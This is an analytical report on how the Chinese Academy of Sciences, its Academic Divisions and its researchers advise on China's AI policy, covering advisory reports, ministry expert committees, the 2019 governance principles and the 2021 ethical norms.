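# The Chinese Academy of Sciences as an adviser on China's AI policy

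## What the Chinese Academy of Sciences is and who makes AI policy in China

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) is China's largest research organisation and its national academy for the natural sciences. It is a state body under the State Council, China's cabinet. The new Communist government set it up in 1949 from the institutes of Academia Sinica, the Peiping Academy and some smaller bodies. CAS scientists have helped write national science plans since the 1950s. They advise on artificial intelligence (AI) through written reports, seats on expert committees, lectures to legislators and work on technical rules.

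CAS elects distinguished scientists as academicians, advises the government and runs laboratories, work that many countries divide among separate bodies. The US National Academy of Sciences, for example, elects scientists and advises the government but runs no laboratories. CAS's research institutes employ the people this report calls CAS researchers, and the most important institute for AI is the Institute of Automation in Beijing. CAS's Academic Divisions consist of all the scientists it has elected as academicians. More than 500 academicians met in Beijing in July 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Members Convene in Beijing for Plenary Session* (2026). An academician may work at Tsinghua University and never have held a job at CAS, and most researchers at the Institute of Automation are not academicians.

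### From running the academy to advising the state

The Divisions began as a way to run the institutes. Wang Yangzong, a historian who directs the academy's own history centre, recounts their origins in a 2025 article on their founding mission, *试谈中国科学院学部的初心使命及其历史贡献*. In 1953 the Communist Party group in charge of CAS wanted good scientists to share in the academic leadership of the fast-growing organisation. In 1954 the academy's president sent 645 letters asking specialists whom to appoint, and received 527 replies with 665 names. After bargaining with ministries and a Politburo review, the State Council approved 233 members, and the Divisions opened on 1 June 1955.

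Those members guided the institutes' plans and judged their work, and until 1966 they decided who was promoted to senior posts and who could supervise graduate students. They also led the drafting of the national science plan for 1956 to 1967. Nineteen of the 35 people on the State Council's planning committee came from the leadership of CAS and its Divisions. To carry out the plan, the Divisions promoted the founding of new institutes for computing, electronics and automation, so the academy's main AI laboratory exists partly because of them.

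Political upheaval then stopped the Divisions' work for more than ten years. They came back in 1979 and for a short time had more power than before: a charter of 1981 made the assembly of all members the academy's highest decision-making body, and the members elected a presidium, which chose the president. This lasted little more than two years. The government wanted science to serve economic growth, and two teams of central officials who inspected CAS in 1983 both recommended a change. In January 1984 Fang Yi announced to the members, on behalf of the central leadership, that their assembly was now the state's highest advisory body on science and technology. Membership became an honorary title. (The word "academician" replaced the older "Division member" only in 1994.)

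The members had lost control of their own academy, although the title "highest advisory body" sounds like a promotion. In 1987 CAS also abolished the Divisions' separate offices and handed their work to four headquarters bureaus. In exchange, the members gained a new role as consultants. Fang, Li and Lü (2026), in *中国科学院向科技智库演变的重要转折点*, studied the first consulting projects, which the Division of Technological Sciences organised in the 1980s. They see these projects as the turning point towards a modern think tank and conclude that the reports had a good effect on national reform. All three work for CAS, one of them in the bureau that runs the Divisions, so that conclusion calls for some caution.

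### The letter of March 1986

The best-known success of this period came from a proposal made outside the consulting projects. On 3 March 1986 four members of the Divisions, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, sent it to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader. They argued that China should follow other countries' work on strategic high technology and do its own. Deng took the proposal very seriously, and the State Council drew up a national high-technology research programme based on it. The programme was named 863 after the year and month of the proposal.

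People at CAS still cite 863 as the model of good advice, understandably, since its authors, date and recipient are all on record, as is the programme that followed. Few claims about scientific advice in China, on AI or anything else, are documented this fully.

Wang discusses two other proposals alongside it. Eighty-nine members asked in 1981 for a basic research fund open to scientists nationwide. CAS got one the next year, and in 1986 the State Council turned it into the National Natural Science Foundation. In 1992 six members asked for an academy of engineering, and one opened in 1994, though some members of the Division of Technological Sciences had been making the same request on and off since shortly after 1979.

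The academy's historians picked these three cases, years later, from what Wang himself describes as a large number of proposals, so the cases are not evidence that the Divisions' advice usually works. Wang also counts nearly 400 reports and suggestions over a recent period of about ten years. Nobody has published the share that changed a policy. All three successful proposals were for money or a new institution for scientists, so 863 is weak evidence about how advice to restrict a technology, or to hold companies responsible for it, fares.

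### Who speaks for the academy

Wang ends his article by complaining that, by the end of the twentieth century, the Divisions had become a special body with no direct connection to CAS headquarters or to the institutes. He calls this a waste and a constraint on what the Divisions can do for the academy, and he wants the links rebuilt. He wrote this in the academy's own journal, for an issue celebrating the Divisions' seventieth anniversary. Authors don't usually find fault on such occasions, which is a reason to take the criticism seriously.

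The Divisions and the CAS institutes still have working ties. When the Divisions studied how China could become carbon neutral, they brought in research teams from the institutes and people from universities and industry, as Zhang Tao, a CAS vice-president at the time, recalled in Gan (2026), *事关国计民生！这个“思想库”如何解决“真问题”*. The Divisions' staff bureau also pays institutes to put on public lectures, with up to 400,000 yuan for one series, under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *2026年度中国科学院科普项目征集指南* (2026). But these projects and payments don't give the academicians a say in what the Institute of Automation works on, or the institute a say in what the academicians recommend.

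So "CAS advice" on AI can come from any of several groups:

- Academicians working through the Divisions, who produce consultative reports and shorter academicians' suggestions. Rao Zihe, who chairs the Divisions' consultation committee, told Gan that these express a collective consensus and not anyone's personal opinion.
- CAS headquarters, meaning the president and the Party group, which deals with ministries as one government body with another.
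- Staff who study science strategy for a living. Li (2026), in *中国科学院开展科技战略研究的组织机构演进*, traces the succession of units that CAS has created for them; the present one is the Institutes of Science and Development.
- A CAS working group on AI, which set out 20 fundamental scientific problems for the field in the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026).
- Individual CAS researchers who sit on a ministry's committee or speak to legislators.

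These groups share some people and probably often agree, but no known procedure makes them agree. A sentence such as "CAS recommended an AI law" means little unless the reader knows which group made the recommendation.

### The think-tank mission

In 2025 the central government revised the document that sets the functions, structure and staffing of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), and named it the "national science and technology think tank". The preface to the academy's *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第二十辑* (2026) lists its other two roles, as the highest academic institution in science and technology and as a national strategic research force. CAS had already called itself a "national science think tank" for years.

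In *科技“无人区”怎么走？* (Feng, 2026), Bao Xinhe, an academician who chairs the Divisions' publications committee, explained how the think tank role differs from the 1984 role. He said a think tank in this sense must go beyond advising on a particular technology to judge where world science is heading and make proposals for the country's scientific development and for society as a whole. He compared the older kind of advice to a road map and the new kind to satellite navigation that updates as one drives.

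The practical changes have been more modest so far. The Divisions lead the work, and each of their four committees handles one area: policy advice, academic guidance, scientific culture or public outreach. CAS presented the first results on 9 July 2026 (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing*, 2026). There, the four committee chairmen described plans for book series, conferences and lecture tours, which Ni reports in more detail (*国家科学技术思想库品牌成果在京发布*, 2026). A book on AI in scientific research had already come out in April. CAS has also renamed the series in which it publishes the Divisions' advice, but the June 2026 volume opens with reports from 2021, so the public still reads this advice about five years late. In its announcements, CAS has not mentioned any new duty for ministries to consult the academicians or answer them. The mission gives the Divisions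 a stronger official role and more reason to publish, but it is unclear whether the government will listen to them more.

CAS also shares its think-tank role with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Xi Jinping gave the mission to the two academies together in a speech on 8 July 2026, quoted in People's Daily's *加快建设新时代高水平工程科学技术思想库* (2026).

### Three academies

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is the body the six members asked for in 1992. It has its own president and elects its own academicians in engineering and applied technology. The two academies hold their general assemblies at the same time, and some people belong to both. Thirty CAS academicians were among the engineering academy's first members. Chinese news reports often use the phrase "academicians of the two academies" without distinguishing between them, so an "academician" who comments on AI may have no connection with CAS.

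The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences grew out of CAS's Division of Philosophy and Social Sciences, the only original Division that did not cover natural science or technology, and became a separate institution in 1977. Its scholars work on law and economics, among other subjects. Its name differs from CAS's by one word, so the two are easy to confuse when the subject is AI law.

### Who decides

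None of the three academies makes AI policy on its own authority. National strategy comes from the State Council. Its AI development plan of 2017 set the goal of making China a world leader in the field by 2030. In 2025 it issued its "AI Plus" opinions, which are about putting AI to use across the economy. The targets, in the translation published as CSET's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), include a penetration rate above 70% for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.)

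Below the State Council, several agencies make AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research policy and research ethics, and it created the Governance Expert Committee, which wrote China's first national AI principles. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) makes binding rules for companies that offer AI services to the public, including the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. The industry ministry's role is also growing. One of its vice-ministers said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising AI ethics reviews, according to the Xinhua report *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). An adviser with good connections to MOST is therefore much better placed to influence research funding and ethics codes than the binding rules on chatbots.

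In March 2023 the Party placed a new Central Science and Technology Commission above MOST to decide on major strategy, and made the ministry its executive body. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) describes the whole ministry, now slimmed down, as the commission's office. MOST kept basic research and the large national projects but lost its role in planning high-technology industry to the industry ministry, according to People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Reorganization of China’s Science and Technology System* that the changes moved the overall design of science policy from the State Council to the Party. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University scholar who chairs the Governance Expert Committee, described the purpose in Caixin Global's *Why China Is Restructuring Its Science and Tech Ministry* (2023) as stronger Party leadership and better design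 from the top.

The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (CSET, 2023) placed two national advisory bodies under the new Party commission. The National Science and Technology Advisory Commission survived and now reports to the Party commission, which puts it close to decision-makers. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission lost its standing as a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council and became a committee of experts under the Party commission.

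The reform changed whom the Academic Divisions advise. They keep their title of highest advisory body, and they send reports to Party leaders as well as to the State Council. But the commission at the top has its own advisory body, and there is no public rule on whose advice comes first. Naughton and colleagues expected CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to have seats on the commission, but they based this on how similar commissions work, before the Party had announced any members. If they were right, the academy's leadership gained a seat, but that alone would not give the academicians one.

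The new arrangement was in use within months. In September 2023 ten bodies jointly issued trial measures on the ethics review of research, including some AI research, after the Party commission had approved them. *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, 2023) lists MOST first among the issuers, and lists CAS, the Academy of Social Sciences and the Academy of Engineering separately. CAS acted here as a government body issuing a rule jointly with others. Its signature doesn't show who drafted the text or whether the Divisions had any part in it.

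## Advisory reports from the Academic Divisions

A consultative report comes out of an organised study that may take a year, while an academicians' suggestion can come from a single member.

### How a report comes about

According to *Consultation and Evaluation*, published by the Academic Divisions (CASAD), the Divisions plan their own projects, make suggestions and take on tasks from others. Wang Yangzong adds that the state asks academicians for their views on major decisions and on laws about science and technology, but he gives no example.

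A member who wants to run a full study has to apply. The application needs approval from the standing committee of the member's Division and then from the consultation committee that serves all the Divisions, and the staff bureau has to approve the money. Chen Hesheng, a particle physicist at CAS's Institute of High Energy Physics, applied in 2016 to run a study of computing and data services in research, *前沿与交叉学科科研信息化战略研究* (2016). He proposed a group of three academicians, eight specialists and three secretaries, all from CAS institutes. The budget was 500,000 yuan for one year, including 200,000 for field visits and 150,000 for five three-day meetings. The group meant to visit institutes until August, finish a draft by December and revise it together early in 2017. It planned one report for the public and another for the State Council.

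A leader who reads such a report may write a comment on it, known as a *pishi* (批示). The leader can use the comment to instruct a ministry to act, or simply to record that they have read the text and approve. Advisers value these comments highly, and some funders require them. A Guangdong institute linked to the Chinese Academy of Engineering offers 1 to 2 million yuan for a major study with at least five academicians. In its call for 2026 projects, it requires at least one positive comment from a national, ministerial or provincial leader. That condition rewards advice that a leader is likely to welcome. CAS may not set the same condition.

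The public reads the advice much later, if at all. The top of Chen's form has a space for a secrecy grade, so some reports may never appear. CAS prints others in its yearly book series, usually as extracts of a few pages. Three volumes have prefaces dated June 2026: volume 20, with advice from 2021, *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第二十二辑* (2026), with advice from 2023, and *中国科学院院士咨询建议·第二十三辑* (2026), with advice from 2024. The delay ranges from about two to five years.

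AI takes up a small part of this work. Five of the 95 titles in the three volumes are plainly about AI, and the others range from sugar cane to the Sichuan–Tibet railway. The Divisions produce roughly 40 texts a year, by Wang Yangzong's count. His list of their main subjects includes energy, health and science education but not AI.

### How CAS measures its influence

*以艾滋病防治咨询研究为例 分析中科院学部咨询研究的科学思想库功能* (2006), by Wang Shu and Liu Fengsong of the Divisions' staff, compares the Divisions' reports on AIDS with later government policy to try to work out what the reports had achieved. In 2000 a group led by the epidemiologist Zeng Yi asked for a national leading group under the premier or a vice-premier, more money, and condoms, clean needles and methadone for people at high risk. Starting in 2001, the central government raised its yearly AIDS budget from 15 million to 100 million yuan. The health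 ministry issued a plan for trials of drug substitution treatment in 2003, and in 2004 the State Council set up an AIDS committee under Vice-Premier Wu Yi.

Wang and Liu concede that, for institutional reasons, they can't tell how far the government adopted the advice. In the same sentence they conclude that the reports had an important influence anyway, which doesn't follow. Health officials who read the same infection figures and foreign studies could have chosen the same measures without any help from academicians, and the dates would look identical. (Wang also ran the office that served the Division behind the reports.)

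The AIDS case is still better evidence than most because the advice was unpopular. Some of it conflicted with the laws of the time, and critics accused the group of tolerating vice. When a government later adopts a contested measure, its early advocates have some claim to the credit. But most of the Divisions' AI advice is what nearly every adviser wanted, so we learn very little about the Divisions' influence when the government adopts it.

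According to Wang and Liu, academicians usually ran every stage of a report themselves, from choosing the topic to writing the text, with too few researchers to support them. Quality therefore depended on one person's time, knowledge and interests. Wang and Liu also wanted CAS to track what happened to each report after submission. The Chinese Academy of Engineering has since given much of the support work to a strategy centre. Its 2025 rules for advisory projects make the centre responsible for doing research, organising the reviews at the start and end of a project, and keeping the results on file.

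### Zhang Bo's report on the AI industry

Zhang Bo, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and an academician, led the Divisions' study of how China should build an AI industry. The English version, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendations for the Development of the AI Industry in China*, came out in February 2019.

Much of it is about robots. Zhang's group thought China had little chance of catching the leaders in traditional industrial robots, where four firms (FANUC, Yaskawa, KUKA and ABB) held most of the world market. Chinese robot arms were at least five to ten years behind on reliability and value for money, and China depended on foreign suppliers for precision reducers, servo motors and some sensors. The group was much more hopeful about machines that adapt to their surroundings. China had started AI research in 1978, two decades after the United States, but the field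 had moved slowly enough, in the group's view, that everyone was now at about the same starting point. Deep learning had also shortened the distance between academic work and products. The group therefore saw a chance to skip a stage, and made five recommendations:

1. Plan AI research from the top and concentrate on shared basic technology, with neuromorphic computing (hardware that imitates the brain's networks of nerve cells) as the fulcrum.
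2. Pick demonstration projects of strategic importance, such as assembly lines for fighter aircraft and warships, health care, and homes for the elderly.
3. Strengthen the makers of key components through preferential policies.
4. Set up national innovation centres or state laboratories for AI and intelligent machines, or make better use of existing ones, and link their work to brain science.
5. Train people across disciplines, with new research and training institutions at leading universities and at CAS.

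In its first and boldest recommendation, Zhang's group asserted that neuromorphic computers suit AI problems better than ordinary ones. It hoped that success would create Chinese counterparts of Intel, IBM and Microsoft, so that other countries would not control the key technology again. The group gave no performance figures to support the comparison and did not discuss what China should do if the approach failed.

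The report also makes no recommendations on safety. It does not discuss accidents, misuse, privacy or unfair decisions by machines, and it proposes no regulator or code of ethics. It treats a campaign to "replace people with machinery" as a business opportunity. The group wrote that earlier industrial and information revolutions had together replaced about 5% of human labour and that the new machines might replace up to 60%, but it proposed no help for displaced workers. Because the group's task was industrial strategy, these omissions don't prove that its members were indifferent to risk, but the report gives no reason to regulate AI.

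### Did it shape the 2017 plan?

The State Council issued its AI development plan in July 2017, so Zhang's report could have shaped the plan only if the Divisions submitted it before then. The English version has no submission date. The latest year in the text is 2015, when Japan adopted a robot strategy. Zhang's group discussed two Chinese programmes of that period, "Made in China 2025" and "Internet Plus", but did not mention the 2017 plan. Advisers writing about China's AI industry after July 2017 would almost certainly have mentioned it. The Chinese original was therefore probably finished between 2015 and the middle of 2017, early enough to have shaped the plan.

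A proposal in a Chinese science journal, *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), weakly supports this dating. It appeared soon after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and it shares several of Zhang's themes, including brain-inspired chips and the narrowing gap between research and industry. This shows that the ideas were in print by 2016, but not that the Divisions had submitted their report by then.

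The content of the two texts is weaker evidence than their dates that Zhang's group influenced the State Council. Both treat AI as a national priority, but by 2017 many advisers were saying the same. The group's emphasis on a neuromorphic approach is a better test because it was distinctive, and the State Council took a different view. Its *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) lists the main directions as learning from big data, processing across different media, cooperation between humans and machines, collective intelligence and autonomous systems. The plan describes brain-inspired intelligence as poised to take off, but does not make it central.

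Those five directions suggest the influence of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which usually gets the credit for the plan's intellectual groundwork. Pan Yunhe, one of its academicians, had led a study there on "AI 2.0" with much the same headings. He later headed the strategic advisory committee that MOST set up for the plan in late 2017. The Divisions may have strengthened a case that others were making, but there is no good reason to think Zhang's report was the main source.

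Brain-inspired computing did receive research money. The 2020 call for projects under the plan, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, opens with neural networks modelled on the brain, followed by spiking networks, which imitate the pulses between nerve cells. The industry has developed more slowly. Zhang Xu and Ruan Meihua (2024), in *发展粤港澳大湾区的类脑智能产业*, support the technology but describe even the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao industry as newly formed, with weak links in production and too few uses. Wu Jiaqing and Ren Dapeng (2025), in *我国人工智能芯片发展探析*, still find shortcomings in the performance, technology and supply chain of Chinese AI chips. Their findings support the concern about dependence that Zhang's group raised, which brain-inspired computing, the group's preferred solution, has not yet resolved.

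### Language technology as a security matter

In 2021 a group led by Li Qihu, an academician known for his work on sonar, wrote an advisory report on language technology (speech recognition, machine translation and text analysis). Five pages of it appear in Volume 20.

Li's group began with national security, and most of its evidence was American. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme in 2012 to help intelligence analysts find hidden information in large numbers of documents. In 2015 it named speech recognition and translation among its breakthrough technologies for national security. Pilots could already control some systems in advanced fighters by voice. The United States passed an export control law in 2018 that, by the group's account, restricted several language technologies, and in October 2019 it put Chinese language-technology companies on a trade blacklist. The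 group concluded that Washington was trying to hold back China's language-technology industry. It also gave a diplomatic reason for investment. People in the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, speak many languages that commercial translation serves badly.

The technical assessment was more cautious. Statistical models had succeeded commercially, but they were hard to interpret, learned little from interaction and performed poorly on informal language. They also needed large amounts of good data, which many languages lack.

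The first two of the group's six recommendations addressed these weaknesses. The group wanted researchers to combine statistical learning with rules written by experts, and to connect neural networks to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the relations between them. The third recommendation was for translation centred on Chinese, along with multilingual intelligence analysis. The fourth was for large applications in schools and in courts, where software would help judges give similar sentences in similar cases. The fifth encouraged borrowing between disciplines, such as using voice analysis to help diagnose Parkinson's disease. The last was for more study of Chinese itself, in the hope that the links between the form, sound and meaning of its characters would help machines understand language more deeply.

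OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2021 other companies were building much larger language models. Li's group did not discuss these models. Progress in the following years came mainly from training such models on more data with more computing power, so the group's advice to return to expert rules and knowledge graphs looks dated, but its complaint about interpretability still seems relevant.

In this report, "security" means China's position relative to its rivals. The group treated poor interpretability as a technical weakness but did not discuss it in relation to its own proposal for the courts, where a defendant might want to know why the software suggested a longer sentence. It reported that courts were already using language technology with good results, but gave no figures and no procedure for correcting errors.

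### Warnings

The Divisions were also sending advice about AI's effects on society by then. Volume 20 includes a five-page proposal on the challenges of governing social systems in which humans and machines merge. It dates from 2021, too late to have influenced the 2019 principles. The Governance Expert Committee issued its norms in September 2021, but without the month of the proposal, it is unclear which came first.

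Two 2023 texts in volume 22 continue the theme. One is about the challenges ChatGPT posed for the governance of science and education, and the other is about the ethical risks of frontier research in general. Judging by the titles, the academicians were writing about the institutions they knew best. Neither title suggests advice on the rules for commercial chatbots, which the CAC was preparing that year.

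In 2024, academicians took up a broader problem in a six-page text in volume 23, on content from large AI models "polluting" the system of human knowledge. The usual worry is that false or invented machine text gets into websites and papers, where people and later AI models learn from it. In September 2024, CAS's research integrity committee addressed a related problem among the academy's own staff by issuing *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024), which told scientists and students to check AI-generated material and declare its use. The committee also opposed using AI to generate whole papers or peer reviews. CAS can give such instructions to its own people, but it depends on regulators for the rest of the country.

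The other 2024 suggestion, a four-page text in the same volume, proposes ways to prevent local governments from overinvesting in AI computing centres. Zhang's and Li's groups had asked the state to do more, whereas here academicians were asking part of the state to hold back. If the government had soon afterwards set a specific limit on local building, that would have been fairly good evidence of influence.

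The policy that followed was much less specific. In its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, the State Council (2025) called for a better national layout of computing resources, closer matching of supply and demand, coordination of computing with electricity and data, and better evaluation and risk management of state investment in AI. The timing is consistent with the academicians having influenced the opinions, and the point about state investment is close to their concern. But the opinions contain no explicit limit on local computing centres, and they promote very large computing clusters. National coordination was also not new, since the government had begun a programme to move computing work to western China in 2022. The published evidence supports only the conclusion that the academicians may have reinforced a concern that officials already had.

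### AI in scientific research

The Divisions' largest recent advisory project on AI covers its use in scientific research. The results have reached the public much faster than the older reports did. The academy's journal, the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences, began a series on the subject in its sixth issue of 2026 with the *Preface of National Think Tank in Science and Technology* (2026), and continued it in the tenth issue with the CAS working group's list of 20 problems.

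Part of the project deals with AI as an academic discipline. It defines the field to include ethics and governance, which Zhang's group had not done. Its proposals are more familiar: stronger foundations, more work across disciplines, wider application and better training.

These publications cannot have caused the "AI Plus" opinions, which came out the year before. The State Council had already put science first among six fields for AI, and had called for large scientific models, open datasets and smarter research facilities. The project's members may have shared their views privately before August 2025. If they did not, the project looks more like advice on carrying out a policy the government had already chosen.

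People at CAS had been pressing the idea earlier. Wang Fei-Yue and Miao Qinghai (2023), in *人工智能驱动的科学研究新范式*, urged China to explore AI-driven research more than two years before the opinions. Wang worked at the Institute of Automation and Miao at the academy's university, and they wrote as researchers, not on behalf of the Divisions. Chen Hesheng had raised an older version of the same concern in his 2016 application, where he asked for better computing and common standards for sharing data in fields such as genomics and particle physics. By 2025 advisers inside and outside CAS had been making similar requests for years, so it is hard to credit any one text.

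The Divisions already count the project as a success. In the June 2026 preface to volume 20, the chair of their consultation committee listed planning for AI's transformation of academic disciplines as an achievement alongside the 863 programme and the National Natural Science Foundation, but named no policy that had come from the project.

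## Expert committees, the 2019 principles and the 2021 ethical norms

Ministries also appoint scientists to their own committees. Academicians and CAS researchers who join these committees don't go through the Academic Divisions, and they work with people from universities and companies. Under the 2017 AI development plan, MOST set up a strategy committee that year and a governance committee in 2019.

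### The strategy committee

MOST announced the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee on 15 November 2017, four months after the State Council issued the plan. The committee could advise on carrying out the plan, but it came too late to shape its text. CSET lists 27 members: Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as head, 16 other academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry.

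The list doesn't separate the academicians of the two academies, but at least five of the 16 belong to CAS. The academy elected Mei Hong and Xu Zongben in 2011 (*2011年新当选的中国科学院院士名单*, 2012) and Huang Ru and Liu Ming in 2015 (Xinhua, *中科院2015年新增选61名院士(名单)*, 2015). The fifth is Lü Jian, then president of Nanjing University. When CAS elected them, Mei and Huang worked at Peking University and Xu at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Only Liu worked for CAS, at its Institute of Microelectronics.

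The group of CAS researchers is different and smaller. It includes at least Liu and Xu Bo, who headed the Institute of Automation and was one of the three researchers on the committee.

The same pattern was sharper at the education ministry, which formed an AI expert group for universities in 2018, again with Pan in charge. CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment of the Ministry of Education AI Technology Innovation Expert Group* profiles 19 advisers. Six are CAS academicians, one more than the engineering academy had, and all six worked at universities. No one in the group came from a CAS institute, but this was not a snub, because the ministry was looking for people from universities and companies.

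It is hard to say what the strategy committee achieved. The minister-designate said it would advise on "major deployments" in AI, and one of its industry members, Min Wanli, described the job as strategic guidance, particularly on the AI industry. CSET found press reports of the whole committee attending only two events, the launch and a work conference in February 2019. Its members may have advised ministries often and in private, but they left little public record to compare with later policy.

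### The governance committee

The Governance Expert Committee is easier to judge because it published what it wrote. MOST created it in March 2019 to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), which also gives the seven members:

- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the chair, who already sat on the strategy committee
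- Li Renhan of Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun of Peking University
- Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi of CAS
- Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com
- Yin Qi of Megvii, a company best known for facial recognition

CAS therefore had one of the seven seats. Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. His long list of advisory posts doesn't mention the Academic Divisions, so this report treats him as a CAS researcher and not as a representative of the academicians. The two company members were helping to write principles for their own industry, which may be one reason the principles are so general.

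The committee still existed in 2025, at least formally. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) lists Zeng as a member in April, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Who they are* (2025) lists Xue as chair in July. By then Zhou had left JD.com to direct the Shanghai AI Lab. But conference biographies are poor evidence of activity, since people keep such titles long after a committee has stopped meeting, and the 2019 and 2021 texts remain the committee's best-known work. Newer organisations now work on the risks of the most advanced systems. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the emergence of one of them, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a pivotal moment for governing frontier AI in China.

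### The eight principles of 2019

Writing the principles was the committee's main task for its first year, and it finished in about three months. By the official account, it collected suggestions online, held repeated discussions among experts and consulted various parties. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting. The committee didn't name the drafters of particular clauses. On 17 June 2019 it published eight principles:

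1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and respect human rights, and people should not misuse it.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusion and sharing.** AI should help poorer regions and disadvantaged groups, save resources, and not lead to monopolies over data or platforms.
4. **Respect for privacy.** People have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
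5. **Security and controllability.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, and in time open to audit and supervision.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and others should each know what they answer for, and people should hear about possible risks.
7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should seek a broad consensus on AI governance, with full respect for each country's own principles and practices.
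8. **Agile governance.** Governments and others should find and deal with risks as AI develops, and keep studying the risks of more advanced AI in the future.

Committee members stressed different points when they spoke to China Daily (Zhang, 2019, *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*). Xue worried about data privacy, machine ethics and deepfakes. Zeng said that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social effects of their work, and that whether anyone put the principles into practice would depend on education. Li Renhan was less worried, saying that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think", and wanted regulation to leave room for growth.

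### The clause on more advanced AI

The end of the eighth principle is unusual for a government text of 2019, since most of the other principles deal with problems that AI was already causing. A similar clause had appeared three weeks earlier in the 15 Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released on 25 May. The CAS institutes for automation and computing were among the issuers, along with Peking and Tsinghua universities and an industry alliance that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Zeng was the lead drafter.

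The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* call for "continuous research on the potential risks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human abilities in general, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The English version of the national principles on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation calls for "continuous research and foresight for the potential risks of higher level of AI". Both clauses state their aim in the same words, to "ensure that AI will always be beneficial".

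A translator who knew the Beijing text could have borrowed its English phrasing, but that can't fully explain the similarity, because the Chinese original of the national clause also includes continuous research, potential risks and the word "always". The two documents also share other fairly specific ideas, such as a way for people to withdraw their data and a warning about monopolies over data and platforms.

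Zeng is the obvious candidate for the source of the clause, as he was the lead drafter of one text and a member of the committee that wrote the other. But Huang Tiejun also linked the two texts. He sat on the national committee and was secretary-general of the industry alliance that endorsed the Beijing principles. The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* also lists him as dean of the Beijing academy. It mentions a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI by Gao Wen, a member of the strategy committee, so Zeng was not the only government adviser who took the subject seriously. The national committee had been at work since March, so an idea could have passed from its discussions into the Beijing text, as well as the other way.

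Zeng probably brought the clause to the committee, or at least argued for it. This is one of the better cases for a CAS researcher's influence on a national AI text, because the wording is distinctive and the dates fit, whereas the Divisions mostly used their reports to ask for things that other advisers wanted too. Proving it would take a draft or the recollection of someone who was in the room.

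The national committee also softened what it took from the Beijing principles. The national clause refers only to "more advanced" AI and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The national text omits the Beijing principles' call for caution about applications with huge effects on employment and their warning against a "malicious AI race". TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) described the Beijing text as bland on the surface but credited it with moving the international discussion forward.

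### The norms of September 2021

The committee published its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021, and said they would put the 2019 principles into practice in more detail. According to MOST's notice, the committee drafted the norms after a special study and then asked for opinions. The norms have 25 articles and apply to any individual or organisation that manages, develops, supplies or uses AI.

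The six basic requirements are to increase human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Most of these repeat the 2019 principles. The committee assigned each of the 18 specific requirements to a group of people.

Five of the 2021 norms are for those who manage AI, including officials who write policy, make rules, allocate resources or supervise others. They must set clear limits on their own power over AI and must not use it to violate people's rights. They must also monitor risks and have an early warning system. The committee's inclusion of the state is notable because Chinese texts on AI ethics are usually about companies and researchers.

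Four requirements cover research and development. Developers should review their own work, improve the quality of their data, make systems more secure and transparent, and avoid bias. Another four cover suppliers, who must tell users when a product uses AI, explain what it can and can't do, and give them an easy way to opt out. Suppliers must also prepare for emergencies and plan how to compensate people for losses. The last five cover use. People must not use AI for illegal purposes. They should use it with good intentions, learn to use it properly, avoid misuse, and report security flaws and gaps in the rules.

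The norms contain no penalties, so a company that hid its use of AI from customers would break them but would face no penalty unless it had also broken a law. The committee made itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation, but it had no inspectors and created no procedure for complaints. Ministries, companies and universities "may" write more detailed norms of their own.

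Comparing the three texts on a few points shows how ideas changed between them.

| Subject | Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | 2019 principles | 2021 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced AI | Continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Continuous research on the risks of "more advanced" AI | A general duty to assess and monitor risks |
| Jobs | Caution about uses with huge effects on employment | No mention | No mention |
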